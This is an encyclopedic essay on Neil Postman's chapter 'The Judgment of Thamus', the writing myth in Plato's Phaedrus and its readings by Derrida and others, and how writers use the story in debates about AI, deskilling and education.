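# Neil Postman's "Judgment of Thamus" and its use in debates about AI

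## The story of Thamus and Theuth, and the book that revived it

"The Judgment of Thamus" is the first chapter of Neil Postman's *Technopoly* (1992), a book about what technology does to culture. The title refers to a story in Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, in which an inventor god, Theuth, offers the art of writing to an Egyptian king, Thamus, who answers that it will do the opposite of what Theuth promises. Postman used the story to argue that people should ask what a new technology will undo as well as what it will do. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, writers on artificial intelligence have returned to the story, either to warn readers or to reassure them. Thamus feared that people would stop exercising an ability and would seem to know things they did not, and a program that writes and answers questions revives both fears.

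### The story in the *Phaedrus*

Norman's *Socrates on the Invention of Writing* dates Plato's dialogue to about 370 BCE. The speakers are Socrates, Plato's teacher, who by all accounts never wrote down his own philosophy, and Phaedrus, a younger Athenian with a passion for speeches. They have left the city for the bank of the river Ilissus, and Phaedrus has brought a written speech by Lysias, a professional speechwriter. They talk about love, and then about what makes any speech good. Halfway through, Phaedrus remarks that powerful men are ashamed to leave writings behind, in case later generations take them for sophists, the teachers of argument whom Plato distrusted. Socrates replies that only writing badly is shameful. He returns to the question of what writing well means near the end of the dialogue, with a story set in Egypt.

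Shortly before the story, Socrates compares rhetoric with medicine. He describes a man who knows which drugs warm the body, cool it or make it vomit, but not which patients need them, when, or how much. Phaedrus says that real doctors would think the man mad for imagining himself a physician because he had read something in a book or stumbled on some medicines. Thamus makes much the same complaint about readers, but applies it to every subject.

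In Harold North Fowler's translation, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1* (1914), Theuth is an old god of Naucratis whose sacred bird is the ibis. He has invented numbers, arithmetic, geometry, astronomy, draughts, dice and letters. He takes them to Thamus, who rules Egypt from Thebes, and urges him to share them with the other Egyptians. Socrates identifies Thamus with the god Ammon. Thamus asks what each invention is for and praises or criticizes it as Theuth explains. Socrates says the verdicts would take too long to repeat, so Plato reports only the one on writing.

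Theuth claims that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus first replies that the person able to invent an art is not the one able to judge whether it will help or harm its users. He says that Theuth, as the father of letters, is so fond of them that he has credited them with the opposite of their real power.

Thamus then says that people who learn to write will stop practising their memory, because they will trust marks outside themselves. He distinguishes memory, which a person can call up from within, from reminding, which needs an outside prompt, and says that Theuth has found an aid only to reminding. He reasons that an ability fades when something else does the work that kept it in use, a loss now called deskilling.

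Thamus's last reply concerns wisdom. He says Theuth's pupils will read many things without instruction, and will therefore seem to know a great deal while being mostly ignorant and hard to get along with. In the translation Postman quotes, this fault is called the "conceit of wisdom", which means seeming wise, to oneself and to others, without being so. This charge is separate from the one about memory, because a reader who remembered every line of a book could still have the fault if no one had taught them.

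The story ends without a reply from Theuth, and Plato does not say whether the Egyptians received writing. Thamus offers no evidence for his judgment, which is perhaps why Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up tales about Egypt or anywhere else he likes. Socrates replies that people in simpler times were content to listen to an oak or a rock, provided it told the truth, and Phaedrus concedes that the king is right. The teasing was fair, because although Egyptians did worship a god of writing, Thoth, the French philosopher Jacques Derrida cites a scholarly judgment in *Dissemination* that this tale and a fable about cicadas in the same dialogue are the only strictly original myths in Plato.

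### What Socrates says next

Postman ends his quotation with the king's speech, but in the dialogue Socrates goes on to add his own objection. He compares writing to painting. Painted figures look alive but stay silent when questioned, and written words repeat the same thing however often a reader asks what they mean. A text also reaches everyone alike, those who understand it and those who have no business with it, and when someone abuses it, it needs its father, the author, to defend it. Unlike Thamus's warning about what happens to people who rely on writing, this objection concerns what a text cannot do, and it would hold even if readers' memories were unimpaired.

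Socrates also says that only a simpleton would think written words good for anything except reminding a person who already knows the matter. He compares a writer to a farmer, who might force seeds in a "garden of Adonis" for a festival and enjoy seeing them come up in eight days, but who plants the seed he cares about in proper soil and waits eight months for it. A person with real knowledge will likewise write as a pastime, and to store reminders for a forgetful old age and for others who follow the same path. Serious teaching takes place in conversation, where the teacher can choose a suitable student and answer questions. Socrates ends with a test for Lysias, Homer and the lawgiver Solon. An author deserves to be called a philosopher if he wrote with knowledge of the truth, can defend the work in discussion and can show by speaking how little the written version is worth.

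In *Plato's Prescription*, Sutherland (2022) finds the same attitude elsewhere in Plato. In the *Statesman*, a doctor going abroad leaves written instructions for his patients and changes them if he comes home early and finds their condition different. In the *Theaetetus*, a man writes up a conversation of Socrates from notes and repeatedly goes back to Socrates to fill the gaps. In both cases the writing is useful because someone who can correct it is available. Sutherland concludes that Plato limits writing but does not forbid it, and the text supports this. Some critics of modern uses of the story object that quoting only the king misreads Plato.

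Plato made this case in writing, which has puzzled readers ever since. A copy of the *Phaedrus* cannot answer a question or choose its audience, so it falls short of the standard that Socrates sets in it. Sutherland assumes that Plato meant students to hear the dialogues read aloud at his school, the Academy, where teachers could discuss them and the texts would count as reminders. But Plato must have known that copies would circulate outside the Academy. Sutherland therefore thinks the contradiction is deliberate, because a reader who notices that the criticism applies to the *Phaedrus* itself has to think instead of simply taking Socrates' word. No one can prove that Plato intended this, though it suits an author who taught by dialogue and never speaks in his own voice in this one.

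### *Pharmakon*: remedy or poison

Theuth calls writing a *pharmakon*, a Greek word that could mean a medicine, a poison, a drug in general or a magic potion. In 1968, Derrida first published "Plato's Pharmacy", a long essay based on this word.

Derrida begins with Léon Robin's French translation, in which Theuth calls writing a *remède*, a remedy. That is the sense Theuth intends, but the Greek word can also mean a harmful drug, and the king uses this second sense when he replies that writing will cause the forgetfulness it should cure. The translation hides the fact that both speakers are relying on the same word. Derrida then argues that Plato distrusted even drugs that work. In the *Timaeus*, Plato advises against purging a patient except in great danger, because a drug comes from outside the body and provokes the illness. Thamus similarly objects that writing comes from outside the mind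 and weakens what it should support.

Thamus tries to define writing by sorting things into opposites: inside and outside, true and apparent, good and bad. He puts memory on the good side and writing on the bad. Derrida argues that the *pharmakon* cannot be fixed on either side, because its effect can always reverse, and that writing has no fixed value of its own, positive or negative. He even suggests that the distinction between inside and outside itself arises from something like writing, in which case nobody can use that distinction to judge writing. Still, Derrida says that only a "grossly insensitive reading" could have spread the rumour that Plato simply condemned the writer's activity.

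Sutherland objects that this depends too much on Robin's one word. English translators usually write "potion" or "elixir", and either can heal or harm. His stronger objection is that the passage contrasts reminding with memory, not cure with poison. Thamus tells Theuth that he has found a *pharmakon* for reminding (*hypomnēsis*) and not for memory (*mnēmē*). Sutherland has the better case on that sentence, because Thamus accepts that writing is a *pharmakon* and corrects only what it is good for. But the lines before it support Derrida's reading, because Thamus says there that letters will produce forgetfulness, the opposite of the power Theuth claims for them. The philosopher Bernard Stiegler extended Derrida's idea from writing to media technologies in general, treating each as both poison and remedy.

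Readers of Postman see none of this, because Theuth announces a "receipt for memory and wisdom" in the version he quotes. "Receipt" is an old form of "recipe", once also used for medical formulas. Fowler has "elixir". A more recent version, Plato's *Excerpt from "Phaedrus"*, has "potion", and an older one, Plato's *Phaedrus*, has "specific", meaning a medicine for a particular complaint. Postman's notes and bibliography cite a 1973 Penguin paperback, *Phaedrus and Letters VII and VIII*, without naming a translator. "Receipt" keeps a little of the medical sense but loses the sense of poison. That loss is unfortunate for Postman, who goes on to fault Thamus for seeing only the harm in writing, because the Greek word covers both harm and help.

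Two other phrases in the Penguin version suited him better. Its readers receive "a quantity of information", which sounds like a complaint from the 1990s, while Fowler's "read many things without instruction". The Penguin also calls these people "a burden to society", where Fowler says they are hard to get along with. Postman applies the word "burden" to the invention instead of the people. He says that Thamus saw writing as only a burden, and answers that every technology is both a burden and a blessing. The word comes from the Penguin translator, and readers may not find it in other translations of Plato, but Postman's argument about harms and benefits does not depend on it.

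### Postman and Technopoly

Neil Postman (1931–2003) was an American media critic who taught at New York University from 1959 and founded its graduate programme in media ecology, the study of media as environments that shape the people living in them. His best-known book, *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), argues that television had turned politics, news and other serious matters into entertainment. The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan had drawn on the *Phaedrus* before Postman did. Sutherland quotes McLuhan writing in 1954 that Plato saw writing as mainly destructive, and that every medium favours some human possibilities at the expense of others.

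Postman defines "technopoly", his own term, by contrast with two earlier kinds of culture. In a tool-using culture, religion and custom direct what people invent and limit how they use it. His examples include the code that governed a samurai's use of his swords and a twelfth-century pope's ban on using the crossbow against Christians. In a technocracy, such as nineteenth-century America, inventors and industrialists have escaped those limits, but the older beliefs still have influence alongside the new ones. Technopoly begins when the older beliefs lose that influence. They become invisible without being outlawed, because people have redefined religion, family, politics, truth and intelligence to fit what technology requires. Postman called this "totalitarian technocracy" and thought that in 1992 the United States was the only case. Its assumptions, which he traced to Frederick Taylor's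 *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), are that efficiency is the chief aim of work and thought, that calculation is better than human judgment, and that what nobody can measure has no value.

Postman also defines Technopoly in a way that is closer to the king's speech. He says courts, schools, families and churches protect people from information by telling them what to ignore and how much weight to give the rest. A court does this with rules of evidence, and a university does it with a list of courses. A society becomes a Technopoly when those defences fail and it turns to more technology to manage the information. The readers Thamus describes, who have plenty of information and no instruction, are in that position on a small scale.

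Postman opens a book about twentieth-century America with this Egyptian story partly because he finds in the king's answer several sound principles for thinking about a technological society, along with one instructive mistake. He says these principles foreshadow everything else he will write. In the story, Thamus hears an inventor out, asks what each invention is for, and judges it before it reaches the public, on grounds that have nothing to do with efficiency. Postman thought his own country had lost the habit of judging inventions this way. He introduces the word "Technopoly" only in the chapter's last lines, where he says that Americans have barely noticed what has happened to them, in part because it has had no name.

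## Postman's view: technology gives and takes away, and not to the same people

Postman agrees with King Thamus that writing would damage memory and create false wisdom, but faults him for seeing only a burden in it. He thinks a wiser king would also have predicted what writing would make possible (p. 4). He treats the omission as a lapse, because Thamus gave arguments both for and against Theuth's other inventions (p. 5).

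### Burden and blessing

Postman calls people "one-eyed prophets" if they see only what a technology will do or only what it will undo (p. 5). Most of the prophets around him in 1992 were enthusiasts. He admits that others accuse him of the opposite fault, and answers that someone has to dissent when so many people are enthusiastic. He thinks it is better to err towards scepticism than towards enthusiasm, but that both are errors. His argument is a good reason for a critic to speak up among enthusiasts, but not for expecting a particular invention to do more harm than good.

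Postman's model of a critic who looks at both sides is Sigmund Freud. In *Civilization and Its Discontents*, Freud is glad that the telephone lets him hear a child who lives hundreds of miles away, and then remarks that without the railway the child would never have left town (pp. 5–6). Postman finds Freud too gloomy and would argue that telephones, ocean liners and especially hygiene have made life longer and more agreeable (p. 7). But he admires Freud for acknowledging the gains before counting the losses.

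One obvious objection is that "burden and blessing" leaves open which is larger. Nearly every invention brings some of each, so a person could accept the formula and still support or oppose any particular invention. Postman conceded in *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change* (1998), a talk that briefly restates the chapter, that either the advantage or the disadvantage may be greater. The best reply is that he was offering questions, not a verdict. Grandparents of Media Literacy, a site of recollections about pioneers in the field, quotes some that he published in 1999: what problem does this technology solve, whose problem is it, and what new problems will the solution create? These questions help, since an invention that solves nobody's problem has little benefit to offset its harms. But in the same 1998 talk, Postman also said that the greater a technology's wonders, the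 greater its negative consequences will be. That is a claim about the size of the harms, and he supports it only with examples such as the car and the printing press. Judging by his own answer to Freud, hygiene seems to be an exception.

He is also too hasty about memory. Postman calls it "demonstrable" that writing did the damage Thamus predicted (p. 4), but he does not demonstrate it. The chapter's four notes (p. 201) cover Plato, Freud, the history of examinations and the clock. He came closer to an argument in the 1998 talk, where he said that people without writing prize memory, which is why they thought Solomon, who knew 3,000 proverbs, the wisest of men. People who write, he said, consider such feats a waste of time. This is plausible, and people who stop valuing a skill will probably practise it less, but it does not show that they remember worse when they try.

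### New meanings for old words

Thamus never asks what the Egyptians will write. Postman takes this to show that a technology's structure largely determines how people use it, so what matters is that people will write at all (p. 7). He thinks Thamus would have laughed at the advice to let people write plays but not history or philosophy. A society can keep a technology out, but once it lets one in, the technology "plays out its hand".

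One result is a change in language. Postman worries less about new words for new things, such as "software" or "VCR", which everyone notices, than about old words that look the same but change meaning (p. 8). Thamus feared that people would confuse memory with recollection, and wisdom with mere knowledge. In Postman's account, the telegraph and the cheap newspaper later changed what people meant by "information", and television changed what they meant by "news" and "political debate". Nobody votes on such changes, and schools do not teach them. Postman doesn't give definitions of these words from before and after the changes, so the reader has to take his examples largely on trust.

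### Who wins and who loses

Postman takes the king's warning about false wisdom to mean that people who master a new technology become an elite with authority they do not deserve (p. 9). He connects this with the work of Harold Innis, a Canadian scholar of communication, who used the term "knowledge monopolies" for the power people hold when they control how an important technology works. A new technology can break up one group's monopoly and give another group a new one.

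Postman stretches Plato when he says Innis meant precisely what Thamus had in mind. The readers in Plato's story seem wise but are ignorant, whereas Innis's monopolists may understand their business perfectly well and have power because other people do not understand it. Postman's question about who gains from a technology therefore owes more to Innis than to Thamus.

Postman's first example is television, which has benefited executives, newscasters and entertainers but may gradually end the careers of schoolteachers (pp. 9–10). He reasons that school was a product of the printing press and depends on how much importance people give the printed word. He says that the losers from a new technology have often cheered the winners, and he compares teachers who welcome television to a blacksmith around 1900 who praises the car and expects it to bring him business.

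More than thirty years later, schoolteachers are still at work. Punya Mishra and Marie Heath, who train teachers, write in *The (Neil) Postman Always Rings Twice* (2024) that television has had little effect inside the classroom. They cite Larry Cuban, a historian of education, who argues that teachers "domesticate" new devices by fitting them into the way they already teach. Postman's premise that printing gave rise to schools is also doubtful. In a history of assessment, the education writer Dave Cormier describes priests setting up schools after a 789 edict by Charlemagne, more than six centuries before Gutenberg. Postman's comparison of teachers to blacksmiths is weak too, because cars replaced the horses that blacksmiths shod, while a television cannot answer a pupil's question or notice that the pupil is lost.

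Postman hedged his forecast with "may" and "in the long run", and part of his reasoning still holds even though the forecast has not come true. Mishra and Heath think television changed schools from the outside, because children who grew up with it came to prefer images and sound bites and to expect education to entertain them. A program that can hold a conversation also comes much closer to a teacher's work than television did, so teachers cannot assume they will outlast it just because they outlasted television.

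Computers are the second case (pp. 10–11). Postman grants that they have given power to armies, airlines, banks and tax agencies, and that physicists cannot do without them. He doubts that they have done much for steelworkers, mechanics, musicians, bricklayers or dentists. Institutions can now track these people, look into their private affairs and subject them to decisions they do not understand. Meanwhile, the winners tell them that a home computer will balance a chequebook and keep track of recipes.

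In *Winners, Losers, and One-Eyed Prophets*, the technology critic L. M. Sacasas notes that Postman wrote this before the commercial internet, and finds it a bit dated but still apt. Postman's lines about tracking have aged well, but his claim that almost nothing the losers need happens to them has not, since a musician or a bricklayer can now find customers online. Dividing people into winners and losers obscures the fact that the same person may gain customers and lose privacy.

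Postman denies that anyone plans this. Americans tend to believe that an invention will eventually benefit everybody, and entrepreneurs encourage the belief because it is good for business (pp. 11–12). More importantly, nobody can tell early on who will gain most.

### Clocks, printing presses and school grades

Benedictine monks developed the mechanical clock in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries to keep their seven daily periods of devotion on time. By the middle of the fourteenth century, merchants and workmen were living by it too. Postman, drawing on the historian Lewis Mumford, concludes that capitalism would have been impossible without the clock, and that the monks' invention became most useful to people devoted to making money (pp. 14–15). Gutenberg, similarly, was by all accounts a devout Catholic, but his press put Bibles in people's homes and helped Luther break the Church's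 authority. Postman rewrites Thamus's speech so that the king addresses Gutenberg instead of Theuth (pp. 15–16).

Both stories support Thamus's view that inventors are poor judges of their inventions. But his case for taking the decision away from inventors also requires someone else who can judge better while the invention is new. Postman says that Luther understood the press in a way Gutenberg did not (p. 15), but Luther was writing decades after its invention. Postman doesn't name anyone who understood the clock better than its inventors did.

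His third example is the school grade, which he asks readers to see as a technology. He argues that once people can put a number on the quality of a thought, they will try to put one on mercy, beauty or sanity. Galileo or Thomas Jefferson would have thought it gibberish to call one essay an A-minus and another a C-plus (p. 13). Postman says the practice began at Cambridge in 1792, when a tutor named William Farish suggested it. In a note, he calls this a documented fact, citing a 1979 article by Keith Hoskin.

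There is little documentation for the claim. Cormier quotes the historian Christopher Stray, who found that Hoskin had relied on a short 1967 history of engineering at Cambridge. Only one of that book's sources on Farish mentions marks. That source, an obituary from 1837, forty-five years after the supposed event, credits him with introducing the system of classifying degree candidates by their number of marks. Farish may well have introduced numerical marks, but Cambridge was judging students against each other long before him. Cambridge University Library's *Senate House examination* dates an examination of candidates' relative merit to about 1725, and written answers to 1772. Ezra Stiles was sorting Yale students into four classes by 1785, but he did not invent the approach, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Origin of Grades in American Schools* (2024), since Cambridge examiners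 had already been evaluating oral exams.

Postman's point doesn't depend on Farish, but the real history complicates it too. Musgrave, in *when tests changed*, summarizes Stray's explanation of why Cambridge moved from spoken debates in Latin to written papers. Mathematics and science had become more important there, examiners wanted finer rankings, and people were losing patience with patronage and favouritism. On this account, marks met an existing wish to rank students precisely, whereas Postman argues that the tool created the outlook. The marks and the outlook probably strengthened each other. Postman also leaves out a benefit of marks. A student without powerful friends had a fairer chance on a marked paper than under a vice-chancellor who could hand out honours to his favourites.

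### Can a technology be both fixed and unpredictable?

Postman says that a technology does what its design makes it do (p. 7), and also that its effects are "wildly unpredictable" (p. 12). These claims are in tension but do not contradict each other. The clock could synchronize a whole town from the day the monks built it, but they did not see this. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which games are possible, but no beginner can foresee how a game will go.

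This reply keeps Postman's argument consistent but weakens his advice. He tells readers to admit a new technology with their eyes wide open, which is of limited use if they can't see the important effects until later. The reply also makes the theory hard to test, because anyone can say afterward that the outcome was in the design. Postman himself did not hold to the strict version. The samurai in his example had swords and a code that governed their use, so a society can admit a technology and still restrain it. In 1998 he said that technology's capacity for good or evil depends entirely on people's awareness of what it does for them and to them. That claim gives people a reason to read him, and it is easier to defend than his line about a technology playing out its hand.

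The chapter's last principle is that new technologies compete with old ones for time, money and prestige, but mostly over which view of the world will prevail (p. 16). Postman saw this most clearly in schools, where children raised on television were failing in classrooms built around print. Print had taught logic, sequence and detachment, while television taught quick emotional response. For four centuries teachers had balanced group discussion with the private study that books encourage, and he expected the computer to upset that balance by favouring private study again (p. 17).

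He therefore calls technological change "ecological" (p. 18). Removing the caterpillars from a habitat changes the conditions of survival for everything else in it, and by 1500 the printing press had likewise made a different Europe. The comparison is useful because it prompts people to look for effects far from where a technology is used. But it is an overstatement to say that a technology changes everything, and Postman said in the 1998 talk that some people are not affected at all. He remarked that if he had lived in the sixteenth century, he, as a Jew, would hardly have cared whether Luther or the Pope had inspired a pogrom.

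The ecological view also leads Postman to dismiss practical questions, such as whether students learn mathematics better from computers or from textbooks. He compares people who ask them to a house-dog chewing the meat a burglar has brought (pp. 18–19). He prefers to ask how the computer alters the idea of learning. That larger question is worth asking, but parents and school boards also have good reason to ask the practical one, which is the one a study can answer.

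### Postman's questions and AI

By 1998, when Postman addressed a conference in Denver on communicating religious faith, he had reduced all this to five ideas: every technology is a trade-off; its advantages and disadvantages fall unevenly; it has a powerful idea built into it; it changes its surroundings as a whole; and people come to think of it as part of nature. Only the last adds much to what the chapter says. When Postman asked his students when the alphabet was invented, they were astonished, as if he had asked when clouds or trees were invented. He said that people who see a technology this way will not try to modify or control it. The list is short and easy to apply, and *Questions to evaluate technologies* (2026), a blog post, turns each idea into a question to ask about AI.

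In *Re-sourcing the Mind*, L. M. Sacasas (2024) says most people respond to the story of Thamus either by treating him as the first victim of a moral panic or by thinking he was basically right. Sacasas prefers a third response, Postman's, and uses it to ask why people would let a large language model find their words for them.

Sacasas points out that language models learn from written text, so they could not exist if people had never stored their memories in writing. He also argues that a person who looks everything up remembers less, has less to draw on when trying to say something, and so feels inadequate and is glad of help. Ancient teachers of rhetoric similarly made memory one of their five subjects because a speaker needs a stock of material to have anything to say. Sacasas gives the example of a father who used ChatGPT to write a toast for his daughter's wedding. He thinks the father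 lost more than practice at writing, because searching for the right word is part of how people work out what they think and feel.

The argument is attractive, but Sacasas does not test it. It implies that people with well-stocked memories are less tempted to hand over personal writing, and he offers no evidence that they are. He also mentions the simpler explanation that writing is hard and frightens people, especially when they have to perform it in public. It is also not obvious why a weakness that began with the alphabet should matter only now. He answers that the habits of oral culture lasted for millennia, until digital databases ended them. He keeps Postman's balance by calling the models' achievement impressive and not telling anyone to give them up. He suggests that people restock their minds so that they can find their own words with more confidence.

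Mishra and Heath apply the five ideas to generative AI in schools. On the first, they weigh lessons tailored to each pupil against human connection with a teacher. They also ask what pupils lose when they get answers without struggling, since the psychologist Lev Vygotsky placed learning in the zone between confusion and understanding. On the second, they expect unequal access to create two tiers of both teachers and students. On the third, they go beyond biased training data to a concern closer to Postman's meaning, which is that these programs converse so well that users treat them as people. Children will do this while they are still working out who they are.

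Mishra and Heath acknowledge that much of this is speculation and that such forecasts often fail. They quote a suggestion from a 1933 book that talking pictures might prove as important to education as the wheel was to transport. Films did not transform teaching, but cinema changed society, and schools responded by teaching pupils to watch critically. Mishra and Heath conclude that schools should teach about AI whether or not they teach with it. They differ on one point from what Postman wrote in 1992. He wrote as if a society made its main choice when it admitted a technology, while they stress that people designed these systems and the businesses around them, and can redesign both.

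In *Old Texts, New Tech* (2026), Zach Czaia, a high-school English teacher, applies to AI each of the ten principles that Postman published in *The End of Education* in the 1990s. He says the biggest winners so far are the companies that make the models, followed by experts who already know enough to use them well. The losers include less educated users, whom the models mislead more easily, and poor neighbourhoods that get the data centres. He infers some of this from the link between income and education rather than measuring it. Under Postman's principle that new technologies make war on old ones, he describes AI companies training their models on millions of books and then competing with books for readers' time and attention. He also quotes the educator Jake Tawney, who expects people to define intelligence more and more by how a neural network functions. This is a clearer example of an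 old word changing its meaning than most in *Technopoly*.

Czaia sees far more burdens than blessings, and admits he can slip into thinking that books are good and AI is bad. He corrects himself by remembering that publishers too turn ideas into products to sell. He also criticizes Postman for trusting public schools to create a public with shared ideals. Czaia argues that Thomas Jefferson, one of Postman's heroes on this subject, planned schools that would select a few gifted boys and dismiss the rest, and that American schools have often sorted children the same way since.

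Czaia's best example of a blessing comes from the journalist Karen Hao. A Māori community in New Zealand is using generative AI, with its members' full consent, to preserve a language that might otherwise have been lost. The technology is broadly similar to ChatGPT but has different owners and a different purpose. Czaia attributes the difference to profit, since a small project for one community earns far less than a product meant to do everything. If he is right, Postman's rule that a technology's uses follow from its form needs amending, because those uses also depend on who pays for it.

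## Writers on AI who accept the warning, reject it or say Plato is misread

Most writers who apply the story to AI take it straight from Plato and never mention Postman. They mostly ask whether Thamus was right, whereas Postman asked what Thamus had left out. Girdham, in *Neil Postman's 'Technopoly'*, is an exception. He borrows Postman's point that old words change their meaning, and complains that the "intelligence" in artificial intelligence is not intelligence and that ChatGPT does not chat. The journalist Matt Pearce, in a passage that the blog (Roughly) Daily reproduces, calls Postman's philosophy conservative and traces that conservatism to Thamus.

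### Storing words and composing them

Shahid, in *Plato's Warning About AI*, reads the story through Derrida, from whom he takes the idea that an aid tends to replace whatever it helps. Writing began as a support for speech and soon made speech secondary. AI is supposed to support thought, but Shahid thinks it already shapes how people write, search and decide what to trust. "It tells you what you meant to say," he writes. He does not think anyone can undo the invention, and asks only that people keep making the judgments that matter. Lvovsky, in *The Speaking Kind; or Return of the Pharmakon*, similarly argues that writing changed how people handled language, but that until now only people produced language.

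The main reason for thinking that the warning fits AI better than it fitted writing is that a language model composes text rather than just preserving it, so people who rely on one may lose practice in composing as well as in remembering. Cunha (2025), in *A Perishable Ability?*, considers a future in which people have largely lost the ability to write because machines do it for them. He compares it with the Greek Dark Ages, roughly 1200 to 800 BCE, when Greeks stopped writing. The comparison shows that a society can lose the skill, but not that delegating it to machines would cause the loss. Only a small number of palace scribes had known how to write, and the skill disappeared after the palaces fell. Cunha also wants to protect writing, the skill that Thamus said would weaken memory.

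Language models broaden the king's charge about false wisdom too, because people can now seem wise for what they have apparently written as well as for what they have read. *The AI writing debate is eerily similar to the one that rocked ancient Greece* (Alexander and Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an opinion piece on the bond market that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller published in The Wall Street Journal that August. The piece did not disclose any use of AI. Readers ran it through a detection program, which rated it 100% AI-generated, and Druckenmiller confirmed within hours that he had used AI. He has invested for decades and may well have understood every line, but someone who knew nothing about bonds could now publish equally fluent prose, and readers would have trouble telling the difference.

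Michael Marinaccio (2026) makes the strongest claim, that AI "thoroughly vindicates" Thamus's prediction, though he grants that it may have been premature. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs quotes the passage on his blog. In it, Marinaccio quotes the translation that Postman used, including the phrase "conceit of wisdom". His evidence is that more and more people believe the promises made for AI, which shows that they are enthusiastic but not that they are ignorant. AI also could not vindicate a prediction about writing. If Thamus was wrong about writing, he might still have described a danger that a later invention brings, but that would need its own evidence.

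### Do people always adjust?

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci used the story in a New York Times column in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. In the opening, which The Japan Times reprinted, she describes Plato mourning the invention of the alphabet and asks whether he would say similar things about ChatGPT. According to Robert Zaretsky's summary in *Words, Words, Words*, she answers that people adapted to earlier changes in how knowledge spreads, so they should look for ways to create with the new tools instead of lamenting the skills those tools replace. She recommends that students listen to recorded lectures at home and draft their essays in class. This advice is sensible, but it partly supports Thamus's warning, because there would be little reason to move essay-writing into the classroom if students lost nothing by letting a program do it.

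According to The Baffler's *Think Nothing of It*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others say that the printing press, photography and the calculator unsettled people until everyone got used to them. The essay replies that AI companies have a financial reason to tell history this way, because they need investors and customers. It adds that "Thamus had a point", since few people today could match the memories of those who lived by oral tradition. The motive does not make the history false, but people can get used to a change and still lose something by it, and they are unlikely to miss an ability they never had.

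Sacasas says that even if Plato was wrong about writing, it does not follow that critics of later technologies are wrong too. That is correct, though someone could still argue that a long record of false alarms makes the next one less credible. This would depend on whether past alarms were false as often as people suppose.

The cartoonist David Malki collected such alarms. By January 2011 he had found an 1889 article on the menace of the telephone and a fifteenth-century complaint about the printing press, and his readers suggested Thamus. Malki (2011), in *True Stuff*, offered these as evidence for a hypothesis that people everywhere despise progress. But anyone who looks for complaints will find some, so a few examples cannot show how common they were. Andrew Heisel (2026), in *Americans Didn't Panic About the Telephone. We Didn't Need To*, searched more systematically, reviewing over 40,000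 articles, including every headline about the telephone in a newspaper database for the invention's first thirty years. He found no evidence of panic. If people do not panic about every invention, their alarm about a particular one is harder to dismiss as habit.

### Which skills are worth keeping

On 2 June 2026 the University of Chicago announced that it would give all its students, staff and faculty access to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Cordasco (2026) defends the decision in *No, AI won't deskill students*. He never mentions Plato, Thamus or Postman, but he answers the king's first charge, that an unused ability fades, more fully than Tufekci does.

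Carlo Cordasco, an academic at Sheffield, counts the loss of an ability as deskilling only if people still need it. If AI does a task badly, students still need to be able to do it or at least catch the mistakes, and teachers who mark down bad work will make them learn. If AI does the task well, nobody needs the ability anymore, just as few people need long division now that they have calculators. He admits a third case, in which students need a skill, pass without it and find out too late. He blames the marking for this. Students copied and crammed long before AI, although AI has made it almost effortless to hand in work they do not understand.

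Cordasco also denies that people must be able to produce something to judge it. A good editor can see what is wrong with a novel without being able to write one. Students could therefore learn to judge arguments by assessing machine-written ones, as long as teachers correct them when they judge badly. He makes exceptions for habits that people form best when young, and for emergencies in which a pilot or surgeon has no time to learn. Otherwise he wants people to hand over more work to machines, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to protect a skill.

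Cordasco assumes that students can tell how good the AI is at a task. A student who cannot assess its answer does not know whether he still needs the skill, and Thamus's second charge was that people would not notice their own ignorance. Editors are also a weaker example than they seem, because most have written a great deal. A commenter on Cordasco's essay adds that lifting weights yourself still benefits you even if a machine can lift them. Writing essays may likewise train abilities that people use elsewhere. Cordasco could answer that seminars and oral exams train them too, but universities would have to provide enough of those before students stopped writing for themselves.

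The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah takes a position between Cordasco's and the king's. Appiah (2025), in *The Age of De-Skilling*, an essay in The Atlantic, retells the story without Postman and says that the critics of writing "weren't entirely wrong". Bards once memorized whole epics, and writing made that unnecessary. Writing also let people agree with an argument without having to answer it. But it made legal commentary, reliable history and science possible, so Appiah asks which losses matter.

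He thinks most do not. Some skills disappear along with the equipment, as telegraphy did, and others were drudgery. Losing a third group has mixed results. In the 1970s the sociologist Richard Sennett found Greek men in a Boston bakery judging bread by eye and nose. By the 1990s, men and women of several ethnic groups were tapping icons on a screen there. The new work hurt less and more people could do it, but it paid less, and the workers no longer thought of themselves as bakers.

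Appiah worries more when basic abilities fade and nothing replaces them, because people are then helpless if the machine fails. For some of these abilities, it is enough if a few people keep them. The US Naval Academy, for example, resumed teaching navigation by the stars in case an enemy jams GPS. The worst case would be losing judgment, imagination or empathy, which nobody can maintain for someone else.

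Appiah improves on Cordasco by asking what a skill does for the person who has it, as well as whether the task still needs it, but his categories are harder to apply. He treats it as harmless that a neuroscientist lets language models draft much of a grant proposal. Yet he lists searching for the right word among the habits whose loss would change who people are. Both judgments are reasonable, but the same program does both jobs, and a person who stops searching for words in grant proposals may also stop in letters.

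### Was it ever a moral panic?

Charles Ess, an emeritus professor at the University of Oslo who trained in ancient philosophy, kept finding the story in discussions of moral panics, or public alarm out of proportion to the harm. Ess (2019) asked a mailing list for internet researchers who had first used it that way. Virginia Kuhn, a cinema scholar, replied with an extract from her own work that discusses Janet Murray's *Hamlet on the Holodeck* (1997). Murray treats Plato as an early example of the fear that every powerful new medium arouses. But the passages Kuhn quotes are about Plato banishing poets in the *Republic*, and Kuhn points out that epic poetry was centuries old by Plato's time.

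When he announced his article *The Gardens of Letters*, Ess (2026) dated the moral-panic reading to about 2012 and called it "deeply mistaken". Malki's post is slightly earlier, and his readers already knew the comparison, so it probably circulated online before scholars adopted it.

Ess's best reason comes from the start of the dialogue, where Phaedrus has been memorizing Lysias's speech and at first hides the scroll, hoping to impress Socrates. Here, a story about people who seem wise because of what they have read is a tactful rebuke to young Phaedrus. Ess adds that Plato often uses a *mythos*, a spoken tale, where an argument has stalled, and that a writer as subtle as Plato could hardly have distrusted writing entirely.

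The term also fits the story badly, since Thamus is one critic speaking to one inventor, and Plato describes no public alarm. Writing was not new in Plato's day either. Greeks had been using the alphabet for about four centuries, although books had become common in Athens much more recently. Front Porch Republic's *Centering Humanity in the Age of the Chatbot* (2023) nevertheless calls the alphabet a "wildly disruptive technology" of Plato's day.

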